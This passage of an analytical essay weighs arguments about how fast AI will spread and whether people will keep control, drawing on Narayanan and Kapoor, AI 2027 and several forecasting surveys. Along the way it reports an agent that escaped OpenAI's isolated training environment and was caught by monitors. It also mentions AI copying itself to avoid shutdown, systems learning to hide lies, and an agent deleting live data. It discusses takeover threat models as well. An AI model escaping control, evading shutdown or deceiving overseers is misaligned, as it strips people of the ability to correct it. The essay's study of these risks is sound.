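Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the main precedent is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced steam power with electricity and kept everything else the same, which didn't work well. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, which let them rearrange the building around an assembly line and train workers differently. Narayanan thinks the equivalent change for AI will also take decades and has not really started, even in software. Some obstacles have nothing to do with technology. Air traffic control still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping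 it are obvious. Kapoor points out that even an AI system that answered every legal question correctly could break the rules on who may practise law.

One precedent isn't enough to tell us how long AI will take. A factory had to buy new machinery, whereas an office can try a new model on the day it comes out. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply that instant access removes only one delay, because people still have to change their habits and firms still have to change their structure.

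Like Reed, *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will have to learn many skills by practising in the real world, where safety limits the pace. Self-driving cars took over two decades for this reason. The AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid self-improvement, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The delay may therefore show only that present AI needs far more practice than people do, and this could change. This is a good objection to the claim that learning has a fixed speed limit, but a weaker one to the claim that regulators and customers need time to become confident that a system is safe.

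Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and the pair told these new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. The relevant evidence is how people use AI, so AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026 don't refute their view, and a plateau in capabilities wouldn't confirm it.

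### The work of directing and checking

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that most human work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. Narayanan compares the office worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does all the lifting.

Software is the most advanced example. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands well enough to take responsibility for. AI has shortened the coding, but that was perhaps a third of the work, and the other two parts may be growing. Kapoor says he no longer writes code, though he still has to work out what users want. If engineers produce far more code, a company needs more people to review it and to decide what is worth making.

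Other professions have persisted despite similar predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs many more radiologists than in 2016. Translation software came close to human quality almost a decade ago, but according to Narayanan the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This can happen because customers often want more of a task when it becomes cheaper.

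These cases are good evidence that automating part of a job doesn't have to eliminate the job. They are much weaker evidence about who is in control, because a radiologist who approves whatever the software finds still appears in the employment figures. They also come from a period when AI couldn't do the whole job, and the forecast has to hold when AI can do much more.

### Careful institutions and careless users

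AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the wrong users. Part of their case for slow adoption rests on about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still use decades-old statistical methods because institutions find complex models hard to test. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

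Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious adopters of AI, but AI Futures Project expects the least cautious adopters to determine how fast it spreads. In 2025 the social network X updated its chatbot, Grok, which then began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting violent abuse. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and people kept asking it factual questions. AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

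Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is so large that the surveys must have asked about different things or reached different doctors, and neither figure shows how often doctors followed the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

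Hours of use are a sensible measure of AI's effect on productivity but a poor measure of its influence over decisions, because a decision that affects millions of people can take very little time. In April 2025 the American government announced tariffs whose odd formula matched what four popular AI models recommended. The government denied using AI, and the match doesn't prove otherwise. But if an official did take the formula from a chatbot, a single session would have been enough to influence the tariffs.

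### Users and jobs in 2026

The number of users has grown faster than the guide implied. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that ChatGPT's early growth came from curious people trying it out, and that a year later its user base had only doubled, from 100 million to 200 million. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users, about six times the later figure. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures concern the speed of early adoption, the third of the four stages. They show that AI is now a mass product, but not whether firms have reorganised or whether users check its output.

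Employment data come closer to the fourth stage. In June, The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026) described a strangely quiet labour market, especially in the United States, where few people were being hired, fired or quitting. The averages may conceal changes among the young, which three studies examined:

- **Stanford.** Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is evidence that AI may already have affected one group within a few years, so it bears on speed.
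- **Banque de France.** Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This also bears on speed. Firms that want fewer staff can start by leaving junior posts empty, so hiring may change well before headcount does.
- **Statistics Canada.** The agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at work. This bears on speed too, mainly as a warning against blaming AI for every fall in youth employment.

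Together, the studies are consistent with a change that has begun in a few parts of the labour market and is still far from widespread. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but so would someone who thinks a rapid change has only just started.

None of the three measured control. A firm could keep all its staff and let AI make its decisions, or dismiss half of them and leave the rest in charge. But hiring can affect control indirectly, because people need experience to recognise AI's mistakes, and most of them get it in junior jobs. If firms stop filling those jobs, the number of people able to check AI's work will shrink over the following decades, even if total employment does not fall.

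### The direction of change and its speed

Even if AI spreads slowly, its eventual effects may differ from those of earlier technologies. Williams (2026) makes this point in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* by separating the direction of change from its speed and scale. Supporters of what he calls the superintelligence perspective think AI will soon automate AI research, quickly become far more capable than people, and then transform the world in a very short time. Each of these forecasts combines a direction with a speed and scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics and counts Narayanan among the responsible ones, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and smaller than supporters expect, and that supporters could still be right about the direction.

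The speed of AI development has a large effect on whether people can respond to an attempted takeover. It matters less for gradual loss of control, which depends mainly on the direction of change. People who hand over their influence to AI lose it whether the process takes four years or forty.

Past technology is reassuring about the direction of change only if AI, like earlier machines, leaves people other work to do. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both teams wrote and Asterisk published in November 2025, considers what would happen if no such work were left. It defines *strong AGI* as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Strong AGI would also be better than people at moving to new tasks. The two teams agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, but that it would not be one if developers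 built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

*AI 2027* forecasts that strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within the decade, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think their framework might still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually, but they think the end of that route is too distant to foresee. They make a similar point in their original essay, where they say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers.

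This time limit is reasonable for advice to governments, but it makes any reply to the two-case argument incomplete, because that argument's conclusion has no date. A forecast that people will be in charge in 2060 doesn't show that they will still be in charge in 2100.

The teams also agreed on several shorter-term forecasts. They expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests soon, but thought that in 2029 it might still fail at booking a flight. They also thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast has already proved wrong, at least in mathematics, because an OpenAI system solved the Yang–Mills problem in 2026. The error gives some reason to doubt the figure of 50 years, which depends on what AI will be able to do. It doesn't weaken the argument about slow adoption, because the failed forecast was about capability.

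### Does slow adoption prevent a sudden takeover?

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly challenge ability, one of the four conditions for sudden takeover. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the capacity to change one's surroundings. In an interview quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, Narayanan says that power depends on the environment as well as the AI system, and that "environment is something that we control". For example, a system can't launch a missile if nobody has connected it to one, however clever it is.

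Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will become superhuman at everything that brings power. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI Futures Project replies that experts have repeatedly mistaken the best current performance for the limit. "Superforecasters" outperformed political pundits, and teams with better software then outperformed individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that performance will keep rising, but expect people to improve too because they will be using AI. Their argument holds only while a person with AI does better than AI alone. It also barely addresses hacking, where AI has improved very quickly and attackers need no one's permission to use it.

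Slow adoption should give people time to respond, since they would see failures in a few firms before most firms depended on the technology. But *AI 2027* concentrates on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules and already use their own newest models. If one of them produced a system able to seize power, slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, would make little difference.

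The events of 2026 also challenge the claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. The agent that escaped OpenAI's isolated environment in September was still in training. OpenAI's monitors caught it quickly, which is some evidence that control can work. But the incident shows that AI can create risks through a much shorter causal chain than the one from a new model to a reorganised economy.

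Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI being disinclined to seize power. They and the AI Futures Project agree that alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, remains unsolved. The guide argues that people can control AI without solving it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and give it only the access its task requires. The AI Futures Project considers these methods valuable for present systems but compares relying on them to using a good password to keep out a foreign intelligence agency. Such agencies worry about the loyalty of their own staff because no security measure can fully protect them from disloyal employees.

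The comparison assumes AI far more capable than today's, which is the point in dispute. But past success with weaker systems can't settle it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's scientific panel on AI that preventing incidents now gives no assurance of controlling more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement, which they thought in 2025 was nowhere close. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration makes that view harder to hold.

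### What would keep people in control?

Even if AI takes decades to spread, that does not rule out a gradual loss of human control, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as slow. Ruling it out depends on the separate claim that people won't give up control. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other.

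Critics ask whether the word "normal" would still apply if people handed over most decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses a world in which chief executives defer to AI on many decisions. One contributor replies that the executives might consult many narrow tools instead of one general system. But the number of systems matters less for control than whether an executive could still refuse their advice and keep the company in business.

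Narayanan agrees that such a world could be terrible. In his 2026 keynote he said that AI owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned. His view is close to that of Kulveit and colleagues. The scenario also resembles what the philosopher Adam Bales calls *disenfranchisement*, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes as AI playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Unlike the pessimists, Narayanan thinks people can prevent it.

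AI's unreliability is currently the best support for the belief that companies will keep people in charge. Narayanan says that an agent can now have any two of three properties: it is general-purpose, it does high-stakes work, and it runs without supervision. Companies that automated too hastily have been harmed, for example when an agent deleted live data. They keep people in charge because it is profitable. Narayanan hopes reliability will improve, but each improvement weakens this reason for employing someone to check the AI's work.

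The incentive to remove human checkers may even grow. Once AI writes code almost instantly, a company can get faster only by spending less time on the deciding and checking that people still do. If a rival lets AI do that work too, the company could find that human control is its largest remaining expense.

Laws could help keep people in control even if AI made fewer mistakes than they do. Doctors, for example, would still face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. Similar rules could require a person to answer for decisions in banks or government departments. But a person can be legally responsible for decisions that the system has effectively made, as when an official has ten seconds to approve each recommendation. Countries that fear falling behind may also relax the rules.

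History supports Narayanan and Kapoor less on control than on speed. People kept control of electricity partly because it couldn't run a company or draft a law. The precedent shows that organisations adapt slowly to a powerful tool, but not how they would behave if the tool could take over running them.

In an account of his own work, Narayanan warns researchers against treating agents as "black boxes", which he thinks would lead people to give up control gradually. He also describes a *dependence spiral*, in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and lose what little skill they had. His answer is to learn a task before automating it, and he spends about ten hours a week on new topics and ways of working. A professor can choose to spend time this way, but an employee with a deadline or a firm competing on price may not be able to.

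Narayanan says that keeping control will take policy and hard work and is "not guaranteed", and the guide calls the normal-technology thesis as much a prescription as a prediction. The prescription is sensible and may help bring about the future it recommends. But a critic of the two-case argument needs a reason to expect people to follow this advice when competitors gain by ignoring it. *Who Can Say No?* takes the opposite view, that control usually "is not taken; it is given away". It points to AI developers who admit that they are moving too quickly but say that no company can slow down by itself.

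In their joint statement, both teams agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions, but this agreement may not last. The *AI 2027* team adds that handing over important decisions might make sense once developers have rigorously shown that an AI system is safe. Narayanan thinks that even an aligned AI running the world's companies would be a disaster. If alignment research succeeds, the most common argument for keeping people in charge will no longer apply, and those who still want people in charge will have to persuade everyone else that human control is worth having for its own sake.

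## Whether the argument can be repaired

A defender of the two-case argument who admits that plateaus and stalls are possible can still try to rescue it by saying that these only postpone takeoff, or by counting every future without a fast takeoff as slow. The most promising repair is to give up certainty and estimate how likely catastrophe is.

### Takeoff comes eventually

Suppose progress has stopped, and each year there is a 0.1% chance that it restarts and leads to takeoff. The chance of takeoff is then about 10% within a century, 63% within a thousand years and over 99.99% within ten thousand. Any fixed yearly chance, however small, makes takeoff almost certain given enough time.

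But the yearly chance may not stay fixed. If it starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth of its value every year, perhaps because people come to accept a ban on AI research as part of ordinary morality, the chance that takeoff ever happens is only about 39%. A nuclear war or another disaster could also end advanced industry before takeoff. So the claim that takeoff will eventually happen is also a forecast, and it covers thousands of years.

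Even if takeoff is certain to happen, premises 2 and 3 have to be true when it does. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that takeoff begins and, independently, a 2% chance that researchers find a reliable way to give AI the goals they intend. The researchers would then find it before takeoff about two times in three. Delay could also do harm, because after fifty years of relying on human-level AI, people might have lost the skills they would need to take their work back. So a defender can't simply assume that today's conditions will still hold in 2150.

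Yudkowsky and Soares deny that time makes much difference. They compare AI to unfriendly dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that nobody knows whether slow growth would make a dragon safer, because there are no dragons. The three, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it is about as hard to control as Microsoft. Nobody can just switch Microsoft off, but it can't conquer the world. During that stage people can find faults and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

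OpenAI's experience is good evidence that developers can fix faults they can see, but weaker evidence that they can fix faults a system has reason to hide. As Carlsmith warned, punishing a system for lying may only teach it to lie better. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that the dragon example assumes the point in dispute.

People who disagree deeply about AI can give similar forecasts if the horizon is long enough. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute spent eight weeks trying to find out why 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI disagreed. Most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic finished the project putting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median worried participant put it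 at 20%. For severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% and 40%. The longer question also covered a wider range of harms, so the extra time doesn't explain all of the convergence. But the groups also disagreed about when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

Those two dates call for very different policies. A government that expects to lose control in 2045 might limit training runs now, while one that expects it in 2450 could reasonably leave the problem to people who will know far more about it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for several futures and decide in advance which events would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's estimate for its own research in August 2026, on a roughly similar measure,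 was 26%. A government can plan around a threshold like that, but a prediction that it will "eventually" lose control includes no event to watch for.

### Counting everything else as slow

Defining "slow" as "not fast" protects premise 1, but premise 3 then covers futures in which people may never lose control. A defender can point to other dangers in those futures, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, a war between major powers, or the breakdown of society that Kasirzadeh describes.

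Critics on internet forums complain that this is a bait and switch. When they ask why anyone should fear AI without an intelligence explosion, they are given a list of smaller problems that look much like those of earlier technologies. They expect people to deal with these in the usual ways.

The reply is that several separate dangers can all be real. A house can have faulty wiring and also stand on a flood plain, and it still needs flood insurance if an electrician finds the wiring sound. If five independent dangers each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 23%.

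That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the critics are still partly right. Each danger on the list needs its own evidence and must be bad enough to count as a catastrophe. If one of the five is ruled out, the total probability should also fall, from 23% to 19%. Someone who stops believing in an intelligence explosion but stays just as worried either never gave it much weight or isn't basing the estimate on the dangers.

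The sudden and gradual dangers also call for different policies. Fear of a sudden takeover is a reason to stop the most advanced training runs before anything goes wrong. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly may prefer to let development continue and correct mistakes as they appear. A defender who falls back on the gradual danger may therefore have to give up the proposal to stop those training runs.

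### Robust or unfalsifiable?

An argument is *robust* if its conclusion still has good support after one of its assumptions fails, and *unfalsifiable* if no possible observation would count against it. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a defender can concede a point and keep the conclusion. The two-case argument can look unfalsifiable because rapid progress fits premise 2 and slow progress fits premise 3, so evidence about speed alone can never refute it.

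Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding an unfalsifiable theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour reveals little about what a chatbot wants, because its developers trained it until it behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since nobody trained the coworker to seem friendly. Still, if friendly and hostile behaviour would both fit the theory, neither is evidence for it.

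Defenders sometimes reply that optimists are no better off. If one person expects AI to stay friendly, and another expects it to turn on people only when it is sure to win, both predict the same behaviour until that day. This is true, but most versions of the argument say more than that. Their premises depend on conditions that people can check, at least in part:

| Premise | An observation that would count against it |
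|---|---|
| 1. Takeoff will be fast or slow | AI stops improving for decades although companies keep paying for research |
| 2. Fast takeoff leads to sudden takeover | Very capable systems keep passing up chances to gain power in tests they can't recognise as tests |
| 3. Slow takeoff leads to gradual loss of control | A country hands most of its work to AI, votes to take much of it back, and doesn't fall behind its rivals |

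None of these would resolve the question, and only the second will be available soon. But a defender who agrees that they would lower the chance of catastrophe has a robust argument, or at least a testable one.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups to look for such observations, framed as questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their views, and the worried group would become somewhat less worried if none appeared. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Faster progress on many AI abilities, a major topic of public debate, would have changed few minds.

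In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast and reached a compatible result. Guests with opposing views on existential risk rarely disagreed about present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree on the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can help answer both questions, but much of it doesn't exist yet.

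### Adding up the cases

The third repair replaces "AI development will end in catastrophe" with a probability. The chance of catastrophe is the sum, over all the cases, of the chance of each case multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(case) × P(catastrophe given case)

The cases must not overlap, and together they must cover everything. An "other" category guarantees the second requirement. It would hold plateaus, stalls and anything else that is neither a fast nor a slow passage to far superhuman AI. The following figures are purely illustrative:

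| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Slow | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.47 |

Someone who forgot the "other" case, which has a probability of 0.3, would rescale the first two so that they added up to 1, and would estimate the risk at 0.44 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.63, instead of 0.44. If the "other" case had a probability of only 0.05, and fast and slow kept the same proportions, the correct total would be about 0.60, and forgetting it would hardly matter.

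So any gap in premise 1 defeats the original argument, but it weakens the probabilistic version only in proportion to its size. With these figures, the "other" case would need a probability above 80% to bring the total risk below 20%. Critics may get further by attacking premises 2 and 3. Halving the risks in the fast and slow cases would cut the total from 0.47 to 0.25 without changing any estimate of takeoff speed.

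Some planners already include the missing case. A British government document, *AI Scenarios 2030*, sorts its five scenarios by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. In its "Slow Burn" scenario, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.

With this repair, the argument no longer proves anything, because its conclusion is only as reliable as the numbers, and a reader who dislikes the result can change them.

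### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues avoid the question of speed altogether. They start from an argument with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will destroy humanity if it does. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false. They sort the ways this could happen into four *survival stories*:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough.
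- **Cultural plateau:** people ban the research.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** some powerful systems would destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

This division has an advantage over fast and slow because the date and speed of takeoff can vary within each story. A moderate takeoff or a twenty-year delay therefore doesn't need its own category.

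The difficulties described earlier apply to both plateaus. Alignment doesn't require AI to be benevolent, since systems that cared only about obscure mathematics might leave people in peace. But Cappelen and colleagues expect companies to build AI that serves one group of people against another, and AI systems to compete with people for resources and control. Indifference wouldn't last either, because if a system flew off into space and ignored humanity, its developers would go back to work on one that was more useful to them.

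Oversight has to work for thousands of years. Every safeguard relies on something that can fail, such as a tired operator or a faulty switch, and small risks add up. AI can help improve the safeguards, but it may at times gain new abilities faster than the safeguards improve. Developers who succeed are also tempted to build something more powerful, which the safeguards may not control.

Cappelen and colleagues treat the stories as layers of protection, so that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The chance of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have already failed. They work through several imaginary readers:

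| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk of AI destroying humanity is at least 5% on any reasonable view. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together must succeed in more than 75% of the remaining cases to keep the risk below 5%.

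The arithmetic contains two slips. For a reader who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, the risk of destruction runs from 32% to 81%, so the lower figure should be 32% rather than 24%. Cappelen and colleagues also write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio between their estimates of the chance of destruction. Their estimates of the chance of survival, 99.99% and 34.4%, differ by a factor of about three.

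A more serious weakness is that the percentages in the table are based on opinions rather than evidence, and they are very sensitive to how people apply the method. Suppose the moderate optimist realises that any AI deceptive enough to defeat alignment would probably defeat oversight too, and lowers the last figure from 50% to 20%. The risk then rises from 6.25% to 10%. Cappelen and colleagues' formula allows for this connection, but a reader who fills in the four numbers separately can easily forget it.

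The list may also be incomplete, which is the fault it was meant to avoid. Cappelen and colleagues mention stranger possibilities, such as several hostile AI systems holding one another in check, and invite readers to add a line for "other survival stories". Omitting a layer always makes the risk look too high. A fifth layer with a 20% chance of working, for example, would cut every figure in the last column by a fifth.

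Gradual loss of control also fits the scheme badly. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people can lose the power to make meaningful choices even though every AI system follows its instructions. Cappelen and colleagues count that loss as a failure to survive, but their alignment and oversight stories are mainly about systems that might aim to destroy people. Someone worried about gradual loss of control would want to add the condition that institutions remain accountable to people.

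The taxonomy is more useful for choosing policies than for calculating risk. If a ban is the best hope, for example, safety work can do harm by preventing an accident that would have led to one. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and by 2040 a stronger system defeats the device and destroys humanity. They want people to be ready to use accidents and near misses to argue for a ban, though they don't recommend letting accidents happen.

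### What forecasters expect

Surveys can replace some of the invented numbers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people between October 2025 and February 2026 which of three scenarios would best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. These are levels of ability on a fixed date, so they don't correspond to Bostrom's durations. The average answers were:

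| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The survey had no "other" option, so people who expected AI to stop improving in 2027 had to choose the closest match, which would be "slow". Counting them as "slow" broadens the word's meaning in the same way as the second repair.

An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is harder to interpret. It used similar scenarios in 2025, and *Introducing LEAP* reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%. But titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the panel had been asked a different question, namely what percentage of its members would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose someone thinks rapid progress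 has a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That person should answer 35%. The institute corrected its wording, but nobody knows which question the experts had in mind.

The International AI Safety Report (2026) cites a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI research would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024, which would triple its pace. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR has since estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled.

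LEAP has also asked about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports a survey from May and June, a catastrophe means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave these chances:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
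| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute published no figure for moderate progress. If the risk in that scenario is between 2% and 10%, the economists' probabilities for the three scenarios give a total risk of roughly 3% to 7% by 2100. This crude calculation mixes two groups of people and leaves out any takeover or gradual loss of control that doesn't kill hundreds of millions. Even so, the total is far below the 47% in the illustration. The experts also thought rapid progress was about five times as dangerous as slow progress, because it leaves society less time to adapt. If they are right, it matters a great deal which of the two happens, even though neither is safe.

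Forecasters have a poor record on AI, and they have mostly underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looks back at a tournament held in 2022. Superforecasters had put the chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists had put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

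A more recent forecast may also prove too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. But the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that the combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though too low on AI companies' revenue.

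This record is a reason to give rapid progress a higher probability than the surveys do. It is much weaker evidence about how dangerous rapid progress would be. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than people who did badly.
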